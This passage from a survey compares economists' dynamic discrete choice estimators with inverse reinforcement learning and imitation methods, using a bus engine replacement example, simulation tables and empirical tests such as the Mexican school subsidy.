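With many states, the analyst has to approximate values by a function with fewer parameters than there are states. Choosing the parameters that minimise the average squared temporal-difference error gives the wrong answer when transitions are random, even with unlimited data.

Take a candidate Q with state values V. Its temporal-difference error has two parts:

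r(s,a) + βV(s′) − Q(s,a) = B(s,a) + β [ V(s′) − E[V(s′)|s,a] ]

Here B(s,a) is the Bellman error, r(s,a) + βE[V(s′)|s,a] − Q(s,a), which is zero everywhere at the right solution. The second part is the luck of the draw and averages zero. When we square the sum and average over next states, the cross term vanishes, which leaves

E[ squared temporal-difference error ] = B(s,a)² + β² Var(V(s′)|s,a)

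The variance depends on the candidate, so the search can lower its score by making the possible next states look equally valuable.

Suppose replacement engines are reconditioned and have an even chance of being good or worn. The analyst knows the replacement cost and the choice probabilities, and half of the recorded replacements were of good engines. The true value of a good engine is 1 more than that of a worn one, and β = 0.9. The table compares this true gap in value with the gap that minimises the squared temporal-difference error.

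| Gap in value | Squared Bellman error | β² × variance | Squared temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.112 |

The analyst would therefore understate the gap by 45 per cent. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem because two independent successors of the same state and action would solve it. The product of their errors averages B². But a log contains only one successor for each decision, and with continuous variables the same state hardly ever occurs twice.

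### Solving for the average error instead

Adusumilli and Eckardt's first method, the linear semi-gradient, does not square the error. It approximates h by a weighted sum of basis functions φ, such as the state variables and their squares, and chooses the weights so that

average of φ(s,a) × [ z(s,a) + βh(s′,a′) − h(s,a) ] = 0

for every basis function. The luck of the draw enters without a square, so it averages out. There is one linear equation for each basis function, however many states there are. If the basis functions simply mark each combination of state and action, the estimate of h is the same as Hotz and Miller's method gives with observed frequencies.

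Their second method, approximate value iteration, can use any prediction method, including random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. Like GenPQR, it works in rounds. Each round trains a model to predict βh(s′,a′) from s and a, using the previous round's h, and then adds z(s,a) to the prediction. Adusumilli and Eckardt's first draft (2019), which had the same title, relied on basis functions. The published version also covers machine-learning methods.

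Both methods have error bounds that grow as β approaches 1. For the linear method with unlimited data, the error in h is at most 1/(1 − β) times that of the best approximation the basis functions allow, which is a factor of 20 at β = 0.95. Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, object to temporal-difference learning with approximated values for this reason. Adusumilli and Eckardt address the problem by adding basis functions as the sample grows, which shrinks the approximation error, and by correcting the likelihood for the remaining error.

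For approximate value iteration, the bound also includes the error in the initial guess, multiplied by β for each round after the first. Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest 20 rounds as a default, which at β = 0.95 leaves 38 per cent of the initial error in the bound. As with GenPQR, any part of this error that is the same for all actions cancels. They also suggest starting from the linear estimate, which is quick to compute and makes the initial error small.

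The main simulation concerns a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. Its profit depends on five continuous variables and on whether it was already in the market, and the analyst must estimate seven reward weights. Each simulated data set follows 3,000 firms for only two periods. The new estimators had about a tenth of the average squared error of choice-probability estimators that divide the variables into bands. They did about as well as or better than a specialised method that applies to fewer models, and the linear version ran three times as fast as that method.

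The simulation tests accuracy when the analyst does not know the transition law, but not when the problem is too large to solve, because Adusumilli and Eckardt generated the data by solving the firm's problem exactly on a grid of 15,552 states.

This advantage may matter more when several firms compete. With ten rivals that each stay in or out, the usual methods average over 1,024 combinations of rivals' actions in every state. Temporal-difference estimation avoids this averaging because the recorded next state already reflects what the rivals did. In a simulated entry game, the estimates were centred close to the true weights, and changing the basis from second-order to fourth-order polynomials made little difference.

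### When repeated fitting diverges

Kang criticises these methods because repeated fitting can diverge. Suppose that state A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and neither has any reward, so both values are zero. An analyst approximates the value of A by w and the value of B by 2w, so w = 0 is exactly right. If the data contain only records from A and the discount factor is 0.9, each round of fitting sets w to 0.9 × 2w, or 1.8 times its previous value. After ten rounds, a nonzero w is about 357 times its starting value.

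This happens because the analyst approximates the values, builds the targets from earlier estimates, and uses data that do not match how often the policy visits each state. Kang, following the reinforcement-learning literature, calls this combination the "deadly triad". Holding the targets fixed within each round does not help, since they are already fixed that way in the example.

In this example the rounds converge if more than two thirds of the records come from B. In a long log nearly all the records would come from B, because the process never leaves it. Adusumilli and Eckardt estimate the value of the behaviour that produced the log, and assume that the records follow that behaviour's long-run distribution, as they approximately would in a long log. Under this assumption, discounting shrinks the error each round, and fitting a linear function does not enlarge it. A log of newly bought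 buses over a few months might not satisfy the assumption, because it would contain too many new engines.

The analysis of neural networks and random forests assumes that the method can approximate every target it might have to fit. This is stronger than realisability, the assumption that the method can represent the final answer. The example satisfies realisability because w = 0 is correct, but it fails the stronger assumption because the targets for A and B are equal and no nonzero w makes w and 2w equal.

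In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) call approximate value iteration "unstable" for this reason. They cite Jiang and Xie's 2024 finding that such methods can diverge even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true answer. That finding does not contradict Adusumilli and Eckardt's theorem, which makes the stronger assumption. Adusumilli and Eckardt recommend checking whether successive estimates converge, which gives analysts some warning of instability.

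### Estimating the variance and subtracting it

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain keep the squared error and remove its bias. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, trains one network for Q and another, ζ(s,a), to predict the average value of the next state. If ζ is accurate, the average of [V(s′) − ζ(s,a)]² is the variance that has to be subtracted.

The Bellman error can be calculated only where the reward is known, so the method uses an anchor action. It searches for the Q that minimises

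average of −log π_Q(a|s) + λ × average over anchor records of { [ r(s,a) + βV(s′) − Q(s,a) ]² − β² [ V(s′) − ζ(s,a) ]² }

where π_Q is the softmax policy for Q and λ is a positive weight. The first term fits the observed choices, and the second fixes the level of Q in each state. A poor ζ would make the subtraction too large, so ζ is chosen to maximise the expression. The algorithm alternates between small steps that improve ζ and small steps that improve Q. With the reconditioned engines, an accurate ζ removes the variance column of the table, and the minimum moves to the true gap of 1. The rewards of the other actions are then Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a), so the method never estimates the transition law.

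The main theoretical claim is that this search converges to the global minimum of the loss, even though the problem is not convex. The proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared norm of the loss's gradient is at least a positive constant times the gap between the loss and its minimum. The search therefore cannot stall at a point that is flat but not optimal. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain prove that the choice term and the Bellman term each satisfy the condition and that their sum does too, although sums of such functions do not in general. The error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of gradient steps, and the statistical error in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records.

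When Q comes from a neural network, a loss can satisfy the condition as a function of Q but not as a function of the network's weights. For example, if Q = w² and the loss is (Q − 1)², the slope with respect to w is zero at w = 0, although the loss there is 1. The guarantee therefore depends on the network as well as the loss. It also still assumes realisability, which means that the network can represent the true Q.

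The GLADIUS paper tests the method on simulated versions of Rust's bus problem, including one with a very large state space. The abstract reports that GLADIUS "consistently outperforms" the alternatives, while the introduction more cautiously says it outperforms or matches them. The advantage should be greatest in the large problem, where methods that estimate a full transition law become impractical. The paper gives nested fixed point the same statistical rate as GLADIUS, so the reasons to prefer GLADIUS are that it scales to larger problems and doesn't need a transition model.

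### Updating the policy once per step

*Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia) reduces the computation in another way. Its algorithm improves the policy once, adjusts the reward, and repeats, instead of solving the whole decision problem for each guess at the reward. To adjust the reward, it changes the parameters to raise the total reward of a recorded trajectory relative to that of one simulated from the current policy.

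The shortcut works because a small change in the reward usually changes the best policy only slightly. In the feature-matching example, the first step moved the weights from zero to 0.13 and −0.17. At those weights, a full solution gives a replacement rate of 44.0 per cent for good engines, and a single policy update starting from even odds gives 44.2 per cent.

The reward can be a neural network. The algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² to bring the gradient of the likelihood within ε of zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate, but if the reward is nonlinear, a point with zero gradient may not maximize the likelihood. The likelihood here is the discounted one that corresponds to feature matching, not Rust's original.

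Zeng, Hong and Garcia assume that the analyst knows the transition law or can draw new transitions from the environment. This assumption suits robotics, where a simulator is usually available. They report that their method outperformed other IRL and imitation methods in simulated robot-control tasks, including when they used the recovered rewards to train a policy in a changed environment. An economist with only a log of past decisions would have to estimate a transition model first, as the later offline version of their method does.

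### Shorter simulations

Khwaja and Srivastava use temporal differences to speed up conditional choice simulation, an older method that already has a transition model. In this method, which Hotz and colleagues introduced in 1994, the analyst estimates choice frequencies and transitions, simulates many possible futures from each state and action, and averages the discounted payoffs. The simulated paths must be at least 44 months long at β = 0.9, and 459 months at β = 0.99, to leave out less than 1 per cent of the total discounted weight.

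The newer method stops each path early and uses the current estimate of the value at the stopping point. It also updates the value of every state and action along the path, while the older method updates only the starting pair. Information about distant months then spreads through repeated updates. A second version that updated every visited pair but did not use estimated future values was less accurate when the paths were short.

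A January 2026 draft, marked as work in progress, tests the method on a machine-replacement model and a model of consumers' food purchases. Errors in the parameter estimates were up to three or four orders of magnitude smaller than with the older method, even with paths up to ten times shorter. In a problem with about 5.77 million states, the new method was 6 to 14 times as fast, and its advantage reached a factor of 70 as β approached 1. The largest gains in accuracy are possible only when simulation error far exceeds sampling error, so an analyst with a small log should not expect them.

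The method stores a separate value for each state and action. This avoids the approximation error that Khwaja and Srivastava criticise in Adusumilli and Eckardt's approach, but it still requires dividing continuous variables into bands. The simulations also still depend on the estimated transition law.

### Neural networks with an explicit transition law

An economist with a good transition model can calculate the expected next value directly, which avoids the double-sampling bias. A neural network can then approximate the value function by minimising the squared Bellman error. But if β is close to 1, the level of the values can be far off even when the Bellman error is small. Adding C to every value changes the Bellman error by only (1 − β)C, so at β = 0.9999 a shift of 1,000 changes it by 0.1.

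Such a shift does not affect choices, which depend on differences between values. Rawat and Rust report that Nguyen (2025) therefore subtracts the Bellman error at one reference state from the error at every other state before squaring. Training can then focus on how values differ between states, and Nguyen obtained more accurate policies this way.

*Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) uses a neural network for the reward itself. Hotz and Miller's method computes discounted feature counts once in advance, but a neural network reward has no such counts, so the analyst would have to solve for the state values again after every change to the network.

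Their solution starts from the fact that, for a fixed policy, values are linear in the rewards even if the rewards are not linear in the network's weights. For the engine, the log odds of keeping a worn engine are 0.369, and the rewards must satisfy

0.369 = 0.131 − 0.605 r(good, keep) − 0.154 r(good, replace) + 1.449 r(worn, keep) − 0.690 r(worn, replace)

The coefficients depend only on the observed policy, the transition law and β, so the analyst can compute them once and then test any network by putting its four rewards into the equation. Large problems have too many of these equations to prepare, so Oğuz and Bray combine them at random into a smaller set, with slightly more equations than the network has weights. They then choose the weights that come closest to satisfying the combined equations.

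They report that this cuts the time between network updates from hours to seconds. It also makes restarting the search from many places practical, which matters because a neural reward can create false optima. Searching from 1,000 starting points took 7.7 times as long as searching from one, whereas a traditional estimator would take 1,000 times as long. They prove that the estimates converge to the true parameters as the sample grows, and that a second version of the estimator is statistically efficient.

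The method still requires a large one-time computation. For a network with 10,000 weights, the analyst must first solve more than 10,000 linear systems, each with one unknown per state. The method therefore helps most when the reward is complicated but the states fit in a table, and when the analyst wants to compare several network designs using the same initial computation.

### Beliefs hidden in the successors

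Using recorded successor states also assumes rational expectations, because the log records what happened rather than what the owner expected. An analyst who never writes down a transition law can easily overlook this assumption.

In the earlier example of an owner who was too pessimistic about wear, the true costs were 2 and 1, but the estimates were 1.68 and 0.68. Temporal-difference estimation with the same restrictions on the reward would approach the same wrong estimates, no matter how long the log was. An analyst who asked the owner about engine life could put the stated beliefs into a nested fixed point model and recover the true costs. To use those beliefs in temporal-difference estimation, the analyst would have to replace the recorded successor states with ones drawn from the owner's beliefs.

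Adusumilli and Eckardt argue that their method is robust to a misspecified transition density. This helps when the economist assumes the wrong formula for how mileage grows, but not when the owner is mistaken about how it grows. Standard applications of nested fixed point also assume rational expectations, but they do so through a separate input that the analyst can change.

### When nested fixed point is still the better choice

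Nested fixed point is the better choice when the state space is small and the analyst knows the transition law. Adusumilli and Eckardt acknowledge that it is more efficient than their own estimator in this case. This advantage shrinks as the transition law requires more parameters, and nested fixed point loses the usual rate of convergence when the law has no fixed form.

Predicting behaviour after a change in engine wear requires a model of the new transitions, whichever method was used to estimate the rewards. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain suggest avoiding a transition model by adding the estimated rewards to the logged data and training a new policy on the result. That can work for a change in price, but after a change in wear, the next states in the log are wrong because they were generated by the old wear process. Adusumilli and Eckardt argue that when a counterfactual introduces a new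 transition law, the analyst at least does not have to estimate the old one.

The econirl documentation recommends *TD-CCP*, a software version of their method, when modelling the transitions is the bottleneck. The transitions were easy to model for Zurcher's buses because mileage rose by at most a few bands a month, so a handful of probabilities described them. A computer can also solve a problem with 90 states and two actions almost instantly.

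## What does each field count as success?

Economists usually judge an estimated model by how accurate and how certain its parameter estimates are, and by how well it predicts behaviour under conditions not yet observed. A typical example is the Danish car study, which, according to Rawat and Rust, concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher fuel tax would make most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. That conclusion depends on estimating people's preferences correctly. Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model by how well a machine performs after learning from it, so a robot that scrambles eggs well is a success whatever reward its designers inferred.

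The engine example shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 months of records and knows the transition law. Maximum likelihood estimates the cost of running a worn engine with a standard error of about 0.16 and the cost of a replacement with a standard error of about 0.24. The two estimates tend to err in the same direction. If both are one standard error too high, at 1.16 and 2.24, the fitted policy replaces 18.3 per cent of good engines and 41.6 per cent of worn ones, compared with 20.3 and 40.9 per cent under the true policy.

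An economist's estimate of the price of an engine is 12 per cent too high, and the economist would want to report an interval of roughly 0.46 on either side of it. A machine that followed the fitted policy would lose only about 0.006 from a total value of −4.04, counting the entropy bonus, a loss its designer would hardly notice.

### Why a machine can do without the true weights

Machine-learning researchers have a theoretical reason not to worry about which reward they recover. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee rests on the fact that a weighted sum of features has an expected total equal to the same weighted sum of the feature counts. O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a policy in this form. If θ* stands for the true weights, then

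E[ Σ β^t r(s_t,a_t) ] = Σ θ*(k) × (discounted count of feature k)

The calculation of a policy's reward does not use the learner's weights, so two policies with the same counts earn the same reward even if those weights are badly wrong. The engine's owners have counts of 3.58 for keeping a worn engine and 3.27 for replacing one. They earn about −10.1 in recorded rewards, as does any policy that matches both counts.

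Approximate matching also keeps the totals close. If each count is off by at most 0.1, the machine's total differs from the owner's by at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. This bound covers recorded rewards but not the owner's gains from the hidden shocks.

It also fails if a relevant feature is missing. If the designer records only replacements, the entropy method replaces 32.7 per cent of engines in either state, as shown earlier. The machine then keeps worn engines for 4.07 discounted months instead of 3.58 and earns about 0.5 less than the owner. The matched counts would not reveal this shortfall.

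### Matching behaviour without a reward

One way to guard against missing features is to match how often the expert takes every action in every state. These discounted frequencies are called the occupancy measure. For owners who start with good engines, it consists of four numbers:

| State | Keep | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.15 | 0.80 |
| Worn | 3.58 | 2.47 |

Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected total reward under any reward function, whether or not it is linear in the chosen features. The measure also determines the policy, because dividing an action's occupancy in a state by the state's total occupancy gives the probability of that action. For worn engines, 2.47/(3.58 + 2.47) gives the 41 per cent replacement rate. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore has the expert's policy and no longer needs a reward function.

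Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned this into a practical method, known as GAIL. Their starting point was a result about IRL with a penalty ψ on reward functions. Inferring a reward and then finding its best policy gives the same policy as minimising

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, H is causal entropy, and ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) interprets ψ* as a measure of how similar the two occupancy measures are.

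The choice of penalty determines what the learner must match. If the penalty allows only rewards that are weighted sums of a few features, the learner only has to match the expert's feature counts, and Ho and Ermon warn that it will generally not behave like the expert unless the features are very carefully designed. With no penalty, the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. That is too strict for a large problem with a finite log, because most combinations of state and action never occur in the log and the learner would have to avoid them all.

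GAIL's penalty falls between these extremes. As in adversarial IRL, the policy trains against a classifier, but no part of GAIL's classifier D(s,a) is meant to represent the reward. Suppose the engine machine begins by tossing a coin to decide whether to replace the engine. Its occupancy for replacing a good engine is then 2.75, compared with the owner's 0.80. The best classifier puts the probability that such a replacement is the owner's at 0.80/(0.80 + 2.75), or 23 per cent, so the machine learns to make fewer of them. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the resulting objective as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures minus a small multiple of the policy's entropy. The divergence is zero only if the occupancy measures are identical.

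Once the two measures match, the classifier outputs one half everywhere. It then contains no information about what the owner wants.

Later methods extended GAIL to demonstrations without recorded actions, such as videos. According to *Learning from Observation* (2025), matching how often the expert visits each state is not always enough. In the engine example, the machine that replaces 32.7 per cent of engines, whether good or worn, has good and worn engines as often as the owner does but earns 0.5 less. Matching the moves between states would correct this, because here each move shows which action was taken.

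### What happens when conditions change

A machine with a copied policy has no goal to plan towards when its circumstances change. In the 2018 disabled-ant test described earlier, for example, the copied policy failed, but the ant learned to crawl using the reward from adversarial IRL.

The test is strong evidence that a learned reward can carry over to a new body, but it used a simulated ant and measured how well the ant performed after retraining. An economist would usually want to know how a particular person would respond to a change, which the ant's score cannot show.

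A recovered reward does not always help, either. Suppose good engines stop wearing out, and consider three machines that could take over a bus with a worn engine. The first has the true reward, the second copies the owner's old replacement frequencies, and the third has the rewards recovered by the analyst who wrongly assumed that keeping any engine was free. The first and third plan again for the new conditions and take the best action under their rewards.

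| Machine | What it does with a worn engine | True discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the true reward | Replaces it at once, then never again | 2.0 |
| Copies the old frequencies | Replaces it 41% of the time | 6.2 |
| Maximises the wrong reward | Keeps it for ever | 10.0 |

The third machine does worse than the one with no reward, although the wrong reward explained the owner's original behaviour perfectly. A designer who tested the machine only under the original conditions would not have noticed the problem. Identification therefore also matters to machine-learning researchers when they want to reuse a reward under new conditions.

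### Putting a confidence interval on a flexible reward

Economists' parametric models give standard errors, but these can mislead if the assumed formula for the reward is wrong. Flexible IRL methods don't assume a formula, but they generally lack valid standard errors. Van der Laan and colleagues combine flexibility with confidence intervals by using log π, the logarithm of the choice probabilities, as a stand-in for the reward. The quantities they estimate then depend only on choice probabilities and transitions, both of which can be estimated from the recorded data.

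They cover several such quantities, including the value of a fixed policy and the value of the agent's new behaviour after it loses an option. With a normalisation, they can also estimate a coefficient such as Rust's replacement cost, defined by the best linear approximation to a reward of any shape.

Simply inserting machine-learning estimates into the formula for a value gives a biased answer. Such methods deliberately smooth their predictions, and the resulting bias can shrink more slowly than the random error, so an ordinary confidence interval ends up centred in the wrong place. The remedy uses the influence function, which describes how much each record should shift the estimate. For a policy π₁, with w = π₁(a|s)/π(a|s), the corrected estimate is

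average of V(s₀) + average of ρ(s) { w [ log π(a|s) + βV(s′) − Q(s,a) ] + w − 1 }

The first average runs over starting states and the second over all records. V and Q are estimated values under π₁, π is the estimated choice probability, and ρ(s) is how often π₁ would visit state s, with discounting, relative to how often the state appears in the log. The square bracket is a temporal-difference error, which averages zero if the estimates are right. The term w − 1 corrects for errors in log π and is specific to problems where the reward is hidden.

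A simple case shows the effect of that last term. Suppose the target is the average of log π for worn engines when a coin toss decides whether to replace them, which is −0.710. A smoothed classifier estimates the replacement rate at 35 per cent instead of the true 40.9, which gives −0.740. In the logged data, w − 1 averages 0.409 × 0.5/0.35 + 0.591 × 0.5/0.65 − 1, or 0.039. Adding it gives −0.702, so the error falls from 0.030 to less than 0.009. If the classifier's estimate had been 39 per cent, the error would have fallen from 0.008 to below 0.001. The correction removes the part of the error that is proportional to the classifier's mistake and leaves a much smaller part that depends on the square of that mistake.

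The ingredients therefore need only moderate accuracy. With 10,000 logs, errors somewhat below 0.1 in each are roughly enough, because their products are then below 0.01, the scale of the sampling error. The analyst must also fit the ingredients on different logs from those used for the final average, and every action must have a probability safely above zero. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, under such conditions, their estimator is efficient, meaning that no regular estimator can have a smaller variance in large samples without further assumptions about the reward or the transitions. An analyst who adds such an assumption, in the form of a correct parametric formula, can still get a narrower interval.

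Adusumilli and Eckardt's temporal-difference estimator uses a related correction. It adjusts the score, the gradient of the log-likelihood, to make it locally robust, meaning that small errors in the estimated future terms have no first-order effect on the reward weights. Their reward is a weighted sum of known features, whereas van der Laan and colleagues do not assume a particular form for it.

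The correction reduced the bias at every sample size in simulations with four actions, two continuous state variables and 300 repetitions. The table shows the results for 10,000 logs.

| Target | Bias before | Bias after | Typical error before | Typical error after | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a fixed policy | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 97.0% |
| Value of a re-optimising agent | 0.064 | −0.009 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 94.3% |

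With 2,500 logs, the correction hardly reduced the typical error for the fixed policy. The interval for the re-optimising agent contained the true value only 90 per cent of the time, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow in smaller samples, even when the softmax model is true by construction.

Van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to two older economic studies. In the first, they predicted that barring employees from seeing a physician during the first three days of an illness would reduce discounted visits by about 0.22 per illness. The original study also found a reduction. In the second, removing sterilisation from couples' contraceptive options hardly changed expected births, because most of the affected couples switched to temporary contraception.

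With β = 0.9, both restrictions appear to raise the value of people's behaviour, by an estimated 0.38 for the medical restriction and 0.35 for the contraceptive one, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. These figures leave out the shocks. If the shocks are real payoffs, the gains would become losses, as with the ban on replacing engines. Even valid confidence intervals can't establish whether a measure of welfare should include the shocks.

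### Scoring the same estimates both ways

A method can be scored on parameters, behaviour and results after a change, but few comparisons use all three. O'Briant's study, an economist's test of machine-learning methods, scores them on parameters and running time. It uses data from simulated agents on a five-by-five grid to compare nested fixed point with Abbeel and Ng's projection method, which repeatedly adjusts the reward towards features the expert visits more than the machine does. With hidden payoff shocks and 1,000 observations, nested fixed point estimated a true payoff of 0.95 as 0.94 on average over 20 trials, and the projection method estimated it as 0.93.

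The estimates were much worse when random gusts of wind, rather than hidden payoffs, made the agents depart from their best action. The projection method then estimated the same payoff at 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.65 across trials. O'Briant explains that multiplying every payoff by ten would not change such an agent's behaviour, so its choices reveal little about the size of its preferences. An economist would count this estimate as a failure, but a roboticist might be satisfied, because a robot that planned with 0.58 would still head for the centre of the grid, where the payoff is highest.

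*Bus engine replacement* (2026), from the software package EconIRL, provides a broader comparison. It simulates 500 buses for 80 months each, with 20 mileage bands, a replacement cost of 2 and a running cost that rises by 0.01 per band. The table gives the error in the two cost parameters, the distance between true and estimated choice probabilities, and regret, which is the welfare lost by using the estimated model.

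| Method | Parameter error | Policy distance | Regret, same conditions | Regret, new transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | 0.0130 | 0.0075 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| Temporal-difference | 0.0118 | 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| Causal entropy IRL | Not scored | 0.0075 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory entropy IRL | Not scored | 0.0649 | 0.0987 | 0.0702 |
| Adversarial IRL | Not scored | 0.0528 | 0.0251 | 0.0140 |
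| GLADIUS | Not scored | 0.0095 | 0.0773 | 0.0631 |
| IQ-Learn | Not scored | 0.0420 | 0.4733 | 0.1696 |
| Causal entropy IRL, neural reward | Not scored | 0.0092 | 3.3450 | 1.6305 |

Nested fixed point and causal entropy IRL agree to every digit shown, including estimated costs of 0.012 and 2.011, as two methods for the same model should. EconIRL does not score the IRL parameters because, in general, several rewards produce the same behaviour. The estimated running cost is about a fifth too high, but this barely affects the combined parameter error because the running cost is so small.

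The rankings depend on the measure. GLADIUS comes much closer to the true choice probabilities than adversarial IRL does, but loses three times as much welfare. More surprisingly, the neural version of causal entropy IRL has choice probabilities almost as accurate as those of nested fixed point but by far the largest regret, even under the original conditions. EconIRL does not explain why. Errors of 0.9 percentage points spread evenly over the states would produce a regret of less than 0.01, so either the errors are concentrated in a few states or EconIRL measured regret and distance on different policies.

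These results are weak evidence for choosing between methods. The study has three replications, too few to separate the leading methods. The package's developers designed and ran the study, and EconIRL's code is in an online account under the name of Pranjal Rawat, who co-wrote the survey with Rust. The simulated buses follow the dynamic logit model exactly, which favours methods that assume it. According to EconIRL's commentary, methods that learn only a policy do badly when an action becomes more costly, but the results include no clear example, as the largest regret after such a change is 0.054.

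Standard errors still come mostly from the economists' methods. In a shorter version of EconIRL's *Bus engine replacement*, with five methods, only nested fixed point and Hotz and Miller's method returned them. Both fields could use another of the package's checks, which rejects any counterfactual based on a log that covers too few states and actions, however good the other scores are.

### Predictions tested against events

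In a simulation, researchers can check a counterfactual prediction because they specified the true model. With real people, someone has to change the conditions and observe the result. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used such a change in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). The Mexican government was paying poor rural families whose children attended school, and had chosen at random which villages would receive the payments first. Todd and Wolpin estimated a dynamic model of parents' decisions about schooling and fertility without using data from after the programme began. They then predicted the programme's effects and compared their predictions with the experimental results.

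The model had to predict the response to a subsidy that no family in its data had received. Variation in children's wages made this possible. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, so a payment for attendance should affect the decision much as a lower wage would. The predicted effects broadly tracked the experimental ones.

This success supports structural estimation, but it does not specifically test the assumption of Gumbel shocks. A subsidy is also one of the easier changes to predict because, as in the engine example, the forecast can be right even if the anchor is wrong. A change in what schooling leads to, such as new jobs for graduates, would be a harder test.

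The best-known IRL tests answer different questions.

| Test | What changed | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes in Pittsburgh | Only the trips | Predicted routes and the routes drivers took |
| Google Maps | Only the trips | Recommended routes and the routes drivers took |
| Disabled ant | The ant's simulated body | Rewards earned by rival machines |
| Mexican school subsidy | The payoff from attending school | Predicted and experimental effects on families |

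The taxi and Google Maps tests had far more data than the Mexican one and checked individual choices, but the drivers faced conditions like those in the training data, so a model that had only memorised habits could have done well. The Mexican test checked average responses to a single programme, which a model could get right while predicting individual families badly. The success rates from these tests therefore cannot be ranked against each other.

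A fairer test would fit each field's model to records from villages without the subsidy and compare their predictions of attendance in villages with it. Given the same features and shocks, dynamic logit and causal entropy IRL would make the same predictions if their estimated weights agreed. Comparing a simple reward with a neural one would be more informative, because it would show whether the extra flexibility captures how parents respond to money or only fits the original villages more closely.
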